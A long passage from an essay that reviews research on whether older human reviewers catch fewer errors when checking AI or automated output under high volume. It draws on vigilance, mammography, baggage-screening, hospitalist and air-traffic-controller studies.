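Textor's thesis follows up a 2016 experiment by Pak and colleagues in *Ergonomics*, which used a military version of the same task. Older adults did better when the aid took on more of the work and was right, and the extra help didn't make its failures more harmful. Older adults with higher working memory did better when the aid was right, but older adults did poorly when it was wrong, whatever their working memory.

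This is awkward for the theory, since an organisation needs reviewers most when the AI system is wrong. Leidheiser's results fit the theory fairly well. Among older adults, working memory explained 11% to 18% of the variation in overall accuracy but did not predict complacency. Textor found no relationship between working memory and accuracy in older adults, but found a modest correlation of about 0.3 in younger adults in some conditions.

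A driving experiment gave a more encouraging result. In *The Impact of Working Memory Capacity on Takeover Performance Among Older Drivers*, Yan, Wang and He compared 12 drivers aged 21 to 28 with 12 aged 56 to 67, which is much closer to the age of working reviewers. The simulated car controlled its own speed and steering while the drivers heard a new number every 1.5 seconds and repeated the previous one aloud. Four times, the car met a situation it could not handle and gave no warning, so the drivers had to decide for themselves when to take over.

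Yan and colleagues divided the older drivers into two groups, one with higher working memory and one with lower. The last two rows of the table show how much the car's speed and position varied during the number task, so lower values mean steadier driving.

| | Younger | Older, higher working memory | Older, lower working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the working memory test | 92% | 70% | 41% |
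| Time before taking over | 158 s | 143 s | 80 s |
| Variation in speed | 0.04 m/s | 0.27 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Variation in lane position | 3.5 cm | 4.6 cm | 10.4 cm |

Older drivers with higher working memory did not differ significantly from younger drivers on most measures, even though they scored lower on the memory test. Older drivers with lower working memory drove less steadily. They also took over from the automation much sooner, so they depended on it less, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Yan and colleagues suggest that these drivers were compensating for their difficulties by being cautious.

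The study had only 24 drivers, and the average ages imply that the two older groups had eight and four people. The statistical tests also use more than 1,100 measurements from those drivers, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference between the younger drivers and the better-performing older group is weak evidence that they performed equally well.

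Catching a wrong draft is probably more like the task in the Clemson experiments by Pak, Leidheiser and Textor than like this driving task. A driver can see that the road ahead is blocked and then needs skill to take over safely, but a wrong distance from an aid doesn't look wrong until someone checks it. Good working memory may help more with handling a known problem than with suspecting one.

### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

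Researchers most often propose workload as the explanation. Leidheiser thinks the targeting task was too easy to reveal an age difference, and cites a 2011 experiment in which McBride, Rogers and Fisk varied the workload and found that younger and older adults used automation differently. But Textor also raised the workload and found no significant effect of age.

The experiments raised workload in different ways. As Textor describes the work by McBride and colleagues, people searched for targets under time pressure without help, while an automated alarm assisted them with a second task. In the flight simulation, people also did two tasks by hand. Textor's participants had one main task with more items on the screen, and an aid helped them with it. Older adults may therefore cope worse with additional tasks than with a more crowded version of the same task, which would fit the findings on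 dual-task costs. If so, supervising several agents would be a greater concern for an older reviewer than reading a longer report.

Researchers can use alarms to separate two kinds of dependence. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means doing nothing while it is silent. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors. An AI system that marks suspicious passages in a report creates the same two risks. A reviewer could be good at dismissing false warnings but never read the unmarked passages.

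Time limits could explain the conflict just as well as workload. Older adults had more time in the Clemson theses, while a flight simulation presumably runs at the same pace for everyone. If slowness causes the misses, an age difference should appear when everyone has the same deadline and shrink when older adults have longer. Neither thesis tested both groups with the same deadline, so this explanation remains a guess.

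The map in Leidheiser's experiment also stayed on the screen, so people could check the aid without relying on memory. Leidheiser cites research in which older adults took longer to adjust how much they depended on an aid, but the age difference eventually faded. Both theses averaged results over 160 or 300 trials, which could hide an early difference like this. An older reviewer who uses the same AI system for months might be at a disadvantage only for a while after the system changes.

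### Pathologists using AI advice

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI system. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

On average, the AI system reduced the error in the experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they did.

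The AI system's estimates also misled experts. Doctors need to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample, because one form of DNA testing depends on it. In 38 of 560 decisions, or about 7%, an expert moved from the correct side of this threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 decisions, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The 560 decisions include those in which the AI system was right, so the 7% is not a miss rate, and the figure would be higher as a share of the decisions in which the system was wrong.

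These harmful changes happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But the resulting estimates were less accurate with the countdown, off by 27.8 percentage points on average instead of 19.4. This difference is only suggestive because there were so few cases.

To measure reliance more generally, the researchers calculated how far each expert moved towards the AI system's estimate. If I is the expert's initial estimate, A the AI system's estimate and F the expert's final estimate, reliance is

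|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. Time pressure from the countdown increased average reliance only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.54. In this example, that would raise the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%.

Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in real laboratories usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. They did not analyse age. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI system, and experience usually increases with age, so older pathologists may have been more resistant to its errors. But only five of the 28 participants were over 55, too few to show what happens to experienced people late in their careers.

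### Recognising AI-generated portraits

People's ability to distinguish AI-generated portraits from real photographs falls steeply with age, according to an analysis in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). The last column below is calculated from d′, assuming a neutral criterion.

| Age | Sensitivity, d′ | AI portraits recognised |
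|---|---|---|
| 20s | 2.33 | 88% |
| 30s | 2.27 | 87% |
| 40s | 1.76 | 81% |
| 50s | 1.24 | 73% |
| 60s | 0.87 | 67% |

Older adults were worse at telling real portraits from fake ones. They were not simply more willing to accept a portrait as real, because the criterion, which measures bias toward one answer, was close to zero at every age. Unlike most results from the supervision experiments, this one covers every decade of working life, and the decline is already clear among people in their 40s.

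It doesn't support premise 3, though. Each person judged only 20 images, so high volume can't explain the difference. Familiarity with AI images may explain some of it. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), which probably analyses the same people, those with more exposure to AI were more accurate (a correlation of 0.25 among those tested on a phone). Accuracy also fell more steeply with age on phones than on computers, which suggests small screens were part of the problem. However, few older participants used a computer. A substantial age difference remained after the analysis accounted for exposure and confidence.

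Judging whether a face is real also differs from checking whether a report is correct. A reviewer can compare a draft with a patient's record, but the people in this test had only the picture. Older adults' greater knowledge would help them find many errors in medical or legal text, but would perhaps help very little with noticing a slightly unnatural ear.

### Trust in AI and experience with it

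Older adults placed more trust in the automated reminders in the medication simulation, but other studies don't show that older people consistently trust machines more. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* cites surveys in which older adults were more negative about self-driving cars. In *Measuring Cognitive Workload in Automated Knowledge Work Environments*, younger adults viewed automation more favourably than middle-aged and older adults did, although all three groups performed similarly in a scenario-based survey. A laboratory experiment in the same dissertation found no evidence that age changed how automation affected workload.

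*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) compared 56 younger and 74 older adults who made moral judgments. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in AI, but 84% of the younger adults had used a language model, compared with 12% of the older adults. Age differences in studies of language models could therefore come from experience rather than cognitive aging. Most of these older participants differ in experience from an older radiologist who uses an AI system every day.

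Attitudes do not reliably predict behaviour. Leidheiser's older participants scored higher than the younger ones on a questionnaire meant to measure potential for complacency, but they were no more complacent in the experiment.

### No direct test of the main claim

None of these studies varied both the reviewers' age and the number of AI outputs they had to check in a set time, and a brief search found no study that did. The claim that high review volume causes more misses in older reviewers than in younger ones therefore seems not to have been tested directly.

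To test whether higher volume widens the gap between older and younger reviewers, a study would need two age groups of trained reviewers, each working at both a low and a high volume, with seeded errors in both queues. In the random-search model, the gap for a reviewer who is 20% slower widens by 6 percentage points when the time per output falls from ten minutes to two. Assuming that individual reviewers' losses from higher volume have a standard deviation of 12 points, the study would need about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point widening. That is more than twice as many people as Vincenzi and Mouloua tested in total.

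The harder problem is how long the test would take. To give each reviewer 50 seeded errors at a realistic error rate of 5%, researchers would need 1,000 outputs at each volume. Reviewing them would take 33 hours at two minutes each and 167 hours at ten minutes each, which together is about 33 six-hour days per person. Researchers could shorten the test by planting errors more densely, but reviewers might then be more alert than they would be in a real queue. Planting the errors in work that reviewers are already doing would be more practical.

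## Long sessions and high volumes: lab volunteers, mammogram readers and hospital physicians

Premise 3 is that high review volume overloads people, and overloads older people sooner. Researchers have studied high volume in several other kinds of work, but "high volume" can mean at least four things. Suppose a reviewer checks 120 AI drafts in a six-hour day, at three minutes each, and a manager doubles their volume. The manager could mean any of these:

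- **Faster pace.** The reviewer checks 240 drafts in the same six hours, at a minute and a half each.
- **Longer sessions.** The reviewer still spends three minutes on each draft but works for twelve hours, or works through the breaks.
- **More at once.** The reviewer keeps track of two drafts, or two running agents, at the same time.
- **More practice.** The reviewer moves from half-time to full-time work and checks about 26,000 drafts a year instead of 13,000. Each working day stays the same.

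Premise 3 is mainly about pace, because only a faster pace cuts the time for each draft. Longer sessions might tire the reviewer, and more practice might well make them better. Older people can therefore do fine at "high volume" in a study that doesn't test the premise. The experiments on divided attention and on supervising automation already covered having more to handle at once, so the rest of this section covers pace, session length and practice.

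### Older volunteers on long, dull tasks

Premise 1 leaves out sustained attention. Most of the laboratory evidence suggests that this ability does not decline with age as processing speed does. If it did, long sessions would be a particular problem for older reviewers.

*Age differences in sustained attention tasks* (Vallesi, Tronelli and colleagues, 2021) combined 12 studies with a total of 832 younger adults (average age about 23) and 690 older adults (average age about 68). All of them did a version of the same task. In the standard version, digits from 1 to 9 appear about once a second, and the person presses a key for every digit except 3. Because only one digit in nine is a 3, pressing soon becomes a habit.

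Older adults were much slower to press (g = 1.00), although the true difference may be nearer 0.67, because there were signs of publication bias. They were better at holding back when a 3 appeared (g = 0.59), which means about 72% of older adults do better at this than the average younger adult.

Psychologists call a press at a 3 a false alarm. For a reviewer, it most resembles a miss, such as approving a wrong output out of habit after a run of correct ones. Older adults did better than younger ones at this part of the task, which is the part most like reviewing.

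The advantage varied a lot between studies. Vallesi and colleagues calculate that a new study's result could fall anywhere between −0.37 and 1.55, so younger adults would do better in some settings. Most versions of the task lasted less than 15 minutes, which is short for a test of sustained attention. Only three studies, with tasks of 30 or 50 minutes, reported how errors changed over time. In all three, younger adults made more errors as the task went on, while older adults made fewer or about the same number.

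Vallesi and colleagues cite an earlier review, however, which found that older adults tend to do worse on traditional vigilance tasks like Mackworth's clock, in which people do nothing until a rare signal appears. They also report that age differences can appear when the signals are hard to see or arrive quickly. That fits premise 3 and suggests that pace matters more than session length.

*A Multimodal Analysis of Sustained Attention in Younger and Older Adults* (Robison, Diede and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier experiments in which older adults started out worse than younger adults at telling signals from non-signals, but declined no faster. In a third, older adults performed better than younger adults and declined less.

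Robison and colleagues then ran their own half-hour test on 60 students and 62 adults with an average age of 75. A row of zeros on the screen started counting up after an unpredictable wait of 2 to 10 seconds, and people pressed the space bar as soon as they noticed. Students slowed by about 15 milliseconds from each block of the test to the next, while older adults slowed by about 3, which could easily be chance. The older group averaged 385 milliseconds and the students 364, a difference that was not significant either.

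The researchers also interrupted people at random to ask what they were thinking about. Students' attention was off the task half the time, compared with 23% for older adults. Older adults found the test more demanding, but they were more motivated and less drowsy. These differences in how people felt didn't fully explain why only the students slowed down.

The test shows that healthy 75-year-olds can stay alert for half an hour. They had no wrong items to catch and nothing to judge, so it doesn't show whether they can review well for that long.

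### Are the students trying?

The younger adults in these experiments are usually students, who may be taking part for course credit, while the older adults are volunteers who find research interesting. If the students aren't trying very hard, the comparison makes older adults look better than it should.

Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues (2025), in *Age differences in motivation drive performance during the sustained attention to response task*, tested this with 25 students and 25 adults averaging 69.5 years old. People pressed a key for every digit except 3 and 6. For 25 minutes, the computer kept adjusting the time allowed for each response so that everyone ended up at about 92% accuracy. The researchers then said the experiment was over and announced a surprise extra round, in which the person who improved most in each age group would win £50.

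Both groups became more accurate, but the students improved more. They also described the prize as much more motivating than the older adults did. The older adults had already reported more interest in the task and placed a higher value on it. Hanzal and colleagues conclude that older adults do their best without an incentive, while students hold some effort back until they have a reason to try harder.

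This weakens the case that aging improves sustained attention. Pay, colleagues and the consequences of a mistake motivate reviewers of every age, so an advantage that comes from students' lack of effort may disappear at work. The evidence isn't strong, though. The age difference in improvement was barely statistically significant for overall accuracy. The older adults were also no more accurate than the students to begin with, so the experiment could not show directly that motivation explains the advantage found in other studies.

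A less prominent result is more relevant to premise 3. The computer adjusted the response time to each person, so the experiment measured how fast a pace people could keep up with. Students averaged 0.88 seconds per response over the 25 minutes and older adults averaged 0.83, which isn't a significant difference. So these older adults didn't need a slower pace to reach the same accuracy. But they only had to recognise a digit, which takes almost no working memory, and the students might have kept up with a faster pace if they had tried harder.

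### Over a million women's mammograms

Detection may fall during a long session because people change how much evidence they need before reporting a target (their criterion), or because their attention sometimes lapses completely, rather than because they lose ability. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), one analysis linked the vigilance decrement to a shift in criterion, more lapses and lower sensitivity, but later studies with the same method confirmed only the criterion shift and the lapses.

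The largest test of session length among trained professionals comes from breast screening in England, where two readers independently examine each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 35 women. If vigilance falls during a batch and both readers work in the same order, both will be least vigilant for the women at the end. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in the CO-OPS trial. For a randomly chosen half of the batches, the two readers worked in opposite orders, so that one of them would be fresh for the women at each end.

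The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres. Reversing the order made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order.

The likely reason is that there was little or no decline in detection to correct. The first reader's chance of finding a cancer was practically the same for the 40th woman in a batch as for the first, but the share of women the reader recalled for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer, so readers were raising fewer false alarms.

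But a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the trial at first counted only the cancers that screening found. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues went back to the same data to address both problems. They followed readers through the mammograms of as many as 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also added cancers discovered through symptoms within three years, some of which the readers had missed.

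| Women examined since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.7% | 73.7 s |
| 100 | 3.7% | 60.6 s |
| 200 | 3.2% | 55.1 s |

(These figures come from statistical models that allow for the women's ages and whether they had been screened before, so the recall rates don't match those from the original trial.)

As a session went on, readers got faster and recalled fewer women, and the share of cancers they caught didn't change significantly. The pattern was the same when readers went through the batch backwards, so differences between the women at the start and end of a session don't explain it. It also appeared among sessions of the same length, which means it didn't arise because faster readers chose longer sessions.

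### How flat is flat?

Taylor Phillips and colleagues conclude that screening programmes should let readers work through up to 200 women at a stretch if they wish. Their results rule out a collapse in cancer detection over a session that long, but not a modest decline. The odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further women examined (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

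The English researchers contrast their result with a study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists in Norway, which did find a decline. Detected cancers there fell by 5% over the first 100 women, and false alarms fell by 19%. But the English study also estimated a fall of about 4% over the first 100 women. The two studies may therefore have found a similar effect that was statistically significant only in the Norwegian one.

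A change in criterion can explain both results. In England, the false-alarm rate was 4.7% for the first 30 women of the day and 3.5% for women examined after the 90th. If a reader started by catching 80% of cancers, and the criterion moved while d′ stayed the same, the share caught would fall to 76%. That relative fall of 5% is well within the margin of error.

How much harm such a shift does depends on how often the reader flagged cases before it. Taylor Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers recall so many women with only faint signs of cancer that they can recall fewer of them and miss almost no additional cancers. A reviewer of AI output who already flags very little has fewer false alarms to drop, so the same shift would probably let more errors through.

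Some features of mammogram reading also protect readers. A mammogram stays on the screen, as an AI draft does, whereas a radar operator who looks away can miss a signal. Readers decide how long to spend on each woman's mammogram and when to take a break. In England, a second reader examines every mammogram, although the figures here count only the first reader's decisions.

Neither analysis compared older readers with younger ones, which is the main limitation for the argument from aging. The trial is good evidence that experienced professionals can work for an hour or two without missing many more cancers, but it can't show whether a 60-year-old reader can do this as well as a 35-year-old.

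The Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) describes a study of more than 40,000 examinations with tomosynthesis, a newer technique that produces hundreds of images per examination instead of the usual four. Among radiologists with five years' experience or less, the odds of recalling a woman rose by 11.5% with every hour of the day. The researchers found no evidence of a rise among more experienced radiologists.

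Recalls in this study rose over the day instead of falling, so tiredness doesn't always shift the criterion in the same direction. The decisions that changed were those of the less experienced radiologists, who are presumably younger on average. But the study measured the time of day, not how many mammograms a radiologist had already read, and someone with six years' experience may still be under 40.

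### When baggage screeners work fast

Mammogram readers choose their own speed within limits, while airport baggage screeners work with a queue of passengers waiting. EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous screening, apparently because of laboratory research on vigilance. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) tested whether they could safely screen for longer.

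In a laboratory, 71 professional screeners inspected X-ray images for an hour. Those who worked straight through did as well as those who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, though they reported more distress.

Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month trial at an international airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired. The computer inserted fictional weapons and bombs into images of real passengers' bags, as an organisation might plant errors in a reviewer's queue. In 1,170 sessions, screeners inspected about 250,000 images, more than 6,000 of which contained a fictional threat.

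Screeners caught a smaller share of threats as the session went on when they handled a high number of images per minute, but not when they handled a low or average number. In an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, with sessions of up to 30 minutes, the share also fell over time, by 2 percentage points, but only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, or about one every 11 seconds.

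This is some of the best evidence for the part of premise 3 that applies to everyone. A long session did measurable harm at a fast pace but not at a comfortable one. An organisation that limits only hours, or only outputs per hour, could overlook the effect of combining long sessions with a fast pace.

The result is less certain because screeners weren't assigned a pace at random and because working conditions explained very little of the variation in how many threats they caught. Some of the effect may come from careless screeners who chose to rush, not from overloaded ones. Time on task, pace, time of day and the date together accounted for 1.8% of the variation, while differences between screeners accounted for 9.9%.

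Screeners sent fewer bags for a manual search as the session went on, and they decided faster. Buser therefore thinks that they changed their criterion for flagging bags to save effort and did not become worse at recognising threats. The laboratory study suggests another reason for such a change. Over the first 20 minutes, screeners became less willing to flag bags when one in eight contained a threat, but more willing when one in two did. They seem to have been adjusting to how often threats appeared rather than getting tired.

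The same adjustment could affect people who check AI output. If 95% of drafts are correct, a reviewer may learn within the first half-hour that flagging is rarely necessary. A break would help only briefly, if at all. Planting more errors in the drafts might help more, because the reviewer would see mistakes more often.

None of this is evidence about older people, as the screeners in the airport trial averaged only 31.

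### Mammogram readers by age and yearly volume

Researchers have compared mammogram readers of different ages, but usually alongside yearly volume, which measures practice. In *Do reader characteristics affect diagnostic efficacy in screening mammography?*, Wong, Gandomkar and colleagues reviewed 28 studies. Allegretto reports in *Breast imaging reader characteristics impact performance* that five of the studies looked at readers' age, and that older readers raised fewer false alarms in four of them. In two, they also caught a smaller share of cancers.

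Of thirteen studies of how many mammograms people read, eight found that those who read more caught a larger share of cancers, and four found no relationship. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* also describes mixed results, but with more studies finding no relationship between yearly volume and the share of cancers caught than finding a positive one. In a small pilot, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, radiologists who read 101 to 200 cases a week correctly cleared 58.8% of harmless cases, compared with 74.6% for those who read 20 or fewer. This was the only one of five measures that differed significantly, so it may be a chance result.

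None of this is evidence about overload, because a high yearly volume of mammograms isn't much work. English readers must examine at least 5,000 women a year (the minimum in the United States is 960 examinations every two years). At the average of 69 seconds each, 5,000 examinations take about 96 hours, or roughly two hours a week. A reader can be far above the minimum and still have plenty of time for every mammogram, and a reader with a low volume may have to rush if they read only on Fridays.

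Older readers raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer cancers, which suggests that they have a different threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal. Barlow and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Accuracy of Screening Mammography Interpretation by Characteristics of Radiologists*, which linked about 470,000 mammograms read by 124 American radiologists to later diagnoses of cancer. Radiologists with more years of experience caught a smaller share of cancers and raised fewer false alarms, while those who read more mammograms a year caught a larger share and raised more false alarms. After the researchers adjusted for differences in threshold, neither experience nor yearly volume was related to overall accuracy.

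The more experienced radiologists therefore resemble reviewer C from the first section, who was as able as A but more lenient. Giving them fewer mammograms to read would probably not help, but feedback on missed cancers might.

Years of experience are only a rough guide to age, and Barlow's radiologists were working around 2000, before digital mammography became standard. Older readers may also have been trained to recall fewer patients, in which case the difference would come from their generation's training rather than from aging.

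### Older physicians and their patients

The result that seems most reassuring about older professionals with high volumes comes from *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017), a study of hospitalists, doctors who treat only patients admitted to hospital. The patients were 65 or over and insured through Medicare, the American public scheme. Hospitalists usually work in shifts and take whoever arrives, so older doctors shouldn't have systematically sicker patients. The researchers also adjusted for differences between patients and compared doctors within the same hospital.

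| Doctor's age | Patients who died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% |
| 50–59 | 11.3% |
| 60 and over | 12.1% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 1.3 percentage points, or about one more death for every 77 patients. But among doctors who treated many patients a year, the researchers found no relationship between the doctor's age and patient mortality.

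At face value, this is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. If high volume overloads older people sooner, the age gap should be largest among the busiest doctors, but there was no gap among them.

But the study measured volume over a year. It can't distinguish a doctor who has 12 patients a day for 200 days from one who has 24 a day for 100 days, although the second has half as much time for each patient. Death within 30 days also depends on much more than missed errors, including which treatments a doctor chooses, how well the ward runs and how sick the patient was.

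### Why might busy older doctors do as well as younger ones?

One explanation is that regular practice maintains skill. A 62-year-old doctor who treats patients every day keeps up with new drugs and guidelines, while a colleague who works a few shifts a month falls behind. If that is right, giving older professionals more regular work would help them, as long as each day's load stayed manageable.

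A second explanation is survivor selection. People who find the work too hard cut back or leave, so those who still do a lot of it are the ones who can. Suppose half of the doctors over 60 do as well as doctors under 40, with patient mortality of 10.8%, and the other half have declined and have patient mortality of 13.4%. Their average is 12.1%, the same as in the study. If all the doctors who have declined move to part-time work, only those with mortality of 10.8% remain in the high-volume group, and the age gap there disappears even though practice has protected nobody.

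Both explanations fit the published result, but they lead to opposite advice. If practice protects skill, a part-time doctor of 62 should improve with more patients. But if selection explains the result, that doctor cut back for good reason, and more patients could make things worse. Researchers could tell the two apart only by following the same doctors as their volume changed for an unrelated reason, such as a colleague's retirement, or by assigning volumes at random.

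Selection probably affects the other evidence too. English mammogram readers have to be accredited, read 5,000 cases a year and compare their performance with their colleagues', which may well encourage struggling readers to quit. In the laboratory study, Hanzal and colleagues left out people with low scores on a test for cognitive impairment, and they point out that their older volunteers were probably healthier and better educated than most people their age.

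The evidence that practice makes people more accurate at reading mammograms is weak. In Barlow's study, readers who interpreted more mammograms a year used a different threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal, but they weren't more accurate overall. This leaves open whether reading very few mammograms harms accuracy.

A shift in criterion explains the mammogram results better than the hospital ones. It accounts for older readers raising fewer false alarms and catching fewer cancers, and perhaps for the changes during a long session. But a hospital doctor does far more than decide whether to flag something. A higher threshold for ordering tests might have contributed to some deaths, but the hospital study provides no evidence that it did.

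### Why an overloaded older reviewer may still miss more

None of these studies compared people of different ages while they made difficult decisions at a pace close to their limit, so none of them shows that older reviewers cope with overload as well as younger ones do.

| | Fast pace | Difficult decisions | Compared ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallesi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robison and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
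| Hanzal and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taylor Phillips and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Buser, airport trial | At times | Yes | No |
| Wong and colleagues | Not measured | Yes | Yes |
| Tsugawa and colleagues | Not measured | Yes | Yes |

The gap matters because older people did well when they had time to spare, and a full queue removes that time. In the laboratory, they were careful and took longer to respond, and the task left room for this because recognising a digit is quick. Mammogram readers can spend three minutes on a difficult case because many others take less than 40 seconds. Someone who has to check 240 drafts in six hours has an average of 90 seconds for each, and if every draft needs three minutes, there are no easy cases to make up the difference. If older reviewers stay accurate by slowing down, they could not do so under that workload.

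A study could also miss the effects of overload because people cut their workload before they start making mistakes. An older doctor with too many patients may hand some to a colleague, and a tired airport screener could stop screening, so the data wouldn't show either of them overloaded and making mistakes. A reviewer with a fixed daily quota can't cut back, so results from people who controlled their own workload are a poor guide to how that reviewer would perform.

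Older volunteers held their attention over half an hour at least as well as students, and often better. This is evidence against a simpler version of the argument, that older reviewers need shorter sessions because they can't concentrate for as long. If an organisation sets a lower limit for long sessions, these results don't justify applying it only to older staff.

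## Age and experience in air traffic controllers, pilots and baggage screeners

Air traffic controllers, pilots and baggage screeners make difficult decisions under time pressure, and researchers have compared older and younger members of each profession. These comparisons are the best available test of premise 4, that what holds for laboratory volunteers holds for trained reviewers, but their results conflict. In one experiment, controllers aged 53 to 64 did as well as controllers in their 20s. But older baggage screeners detected fewer weapons than younger ones with the same experience.

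### How expertise could make up for a smaller working memory

A controller may have a dozen aircraft on the screen, each with its own position, height, speed and destination. Nobody can hold all of that in working memory item by item. An experienced controller sees five aircraft descending along the same route as one familiar pattern, so only an aircraft that doesn't fit needs separate attention.

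Screeners may learn in a similar way. A home-made bomb consists of explosive, a battery, wires and a detonator, which may be spread across a bag. Koller, Drury and Schwaninger suggest in *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening* that a trained screener comes to see such separate features as one object. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger write in *Two-component model of security inspection* that a screener who has stored enough examples can recognise a threat from memory instead of working out what it is.

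Experts can also keep the state of a task in long-term memory. A novice who is holding four aircraft altitudes in mind will probably forget them if a phone call interrupts. An experienced controller may remember that the arrivals are well spaced and one freight flight still has to descend, and can continue from there after the call.

People can also hold the list of things to look for in long-term memory. Wiegand and Wolfe (2020), in *Age doesn't matter much*, asked people to search displays for any of several targets they had memorised. Search time grew with the logarithm of the number of targets, so going from 8 targets to 16 added about as much time as going from 2 to 4. Older adults were slower overall, but longer lists slowed both age groups by similar proportions. An older reviewer may therefore be able to look for many kinds of error at once without falling further behind a younger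 one.

Expertise can also reduce the number of actions a task needs. Every instruction from a controller creates more work, because the pilot has to repeat it and the controller has to check that the pilot follows it. An experienced controller who sees a conflict early may solve it with one instruction for a small turn, while a novice who sees it late needs several instructions.

All of these work around a decline in memory or speed without preventing it. Hardy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Cognition and Flight Performance in Older Pilots*, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that flight experience doesn't alter pilots' cognitive decline with age, except possibly in time sharing, the skill of managing several tasks at once. Expertise should therefore help only where a person's knowledge applies to the task.

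### Older controllers in a simulator

In 2009, Ashley Nunes and Arthur Kramer compared 36 Canadian controllers with 36 people who were not controllers. Half of each group were older. Everyone took laboratory tests and did simulated air traffic control tasks of varying difficulty.

Older controllers were slower than younger people on simple memory and decision tests and did about as well as older people outside the profession, according to the University of Illinois' *Older air traffic controllers perform as well as young on job-related tasks*. In the simulations, however, they matched the younger controllers, while older non-controllers did much worse than younger people. Experience helped most with the hardest problems, and older controllers gave fewer commands to achieve the same results, according to AVweb's *Study Shows Older Controllers Can Do The Job*.

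Nunes (2006) reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Degree to Which Domain Specific Experience Can Offset Age-Related Decline*. Experience did little to protect basic abilities but helped more on complex tasks. The age gap among controllers was not largest on the hardest problems, as it should have been if high demand simply overloaded older people sooner.

However, the experiment had only 18 people in each group, so the 95% margin of error on an age difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation either way.

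The older controllers were also people who had stayed in the job. A spokesman for the US controllers' union told AVweb that only 2% of the controllers who had retired in the previous three years had reached the compulsory retirement age of 56. Controllers in Canada can work until 65, but if many of them also leave early, those still working at 60 may be unusually good at the job. Their laboratory scores were ordinary for their age, so they weren't unusually good at everything.

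Some of the difference between controllers and other people may also come from who enters the profession. Arbula, Capizzi and colleagues (2016), in *How Life Experience Shapes Cognitive Control Strategies*, found that trainee controllers were already better than university students at keeping two sets of rules ready and at ignoring distractions before their training began. Such selection can't explain why older controllers matched younger ones, unless it was stricter when the older group joined.

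### Controllers over 50 scored lower in a larger study

Heil (1999), in *An Investigation of the Relationship Between Chronological Age and Indicators*, studied 828 fully qualified American controllers, who took a two-hour computer test in which they watched traffic scenarios and chose how to handle them. They had 25 seconds for each answer and couldn't go back to the scenario. Colleagues and supervisors also rated each controller's work on a scale from 1 to 7.

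| Age | Controllers | Average test score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 or younger | 144 | 189.1 | 4.98 |
| 32–37 | 391 | 192.5 | 5.10 |
| 38–43 | 197 | 193.4 | 5.22 |
| 44–49 | 59 | 190.5 | 5.44 |
| 50 or older | 30 | 178.5 | 4.75 |

Both measures rise with age at first, presumably because controllers gain experience, and both are lowest after 50. The test scores have a standard deviation of 14.3, so the oldest group scored about 1.0 standard deviations below those aged 38 to 43 and 0.74 below the youngest group.

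Nunes and Kramer compared controllers from the two ends of this age range and left out the middle, where Heil found the best performance. Their older controllers might have looked worse beside 40-year-olds. Even at the two ends, the studies conflict less than they seem to, because an experiment with 18 people in each group would fail to detect a gap of 0.74 standard deviations about 40% of the time.

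Heil's computer test also gave controllers less chance to use what they knew, because it didn't use their own sectors of airspace. But ratings of their real work fell after 50 too. Age bias among the raters could explain that decline. Heil thinks bias is unlikely because the computer test showed a similar pattern, although both results for the oldest group depend on the same 30 people.

Earlier studies for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, also found lower ratings among older controllers. A 1973 study of several hundred controllers at 17 busy facilities, summarised in the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, found that ratings fell with both age and length of service. Most of these early studies found that ratings fell steadily with age rather than rising first and then falling.

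Selection could bias Heil's results in either direction. The best controllers often become supervisors, which would lower the average performance of the older ones who remain. Controllers who doubted their own performance may not have volunteered, which would raise that average.

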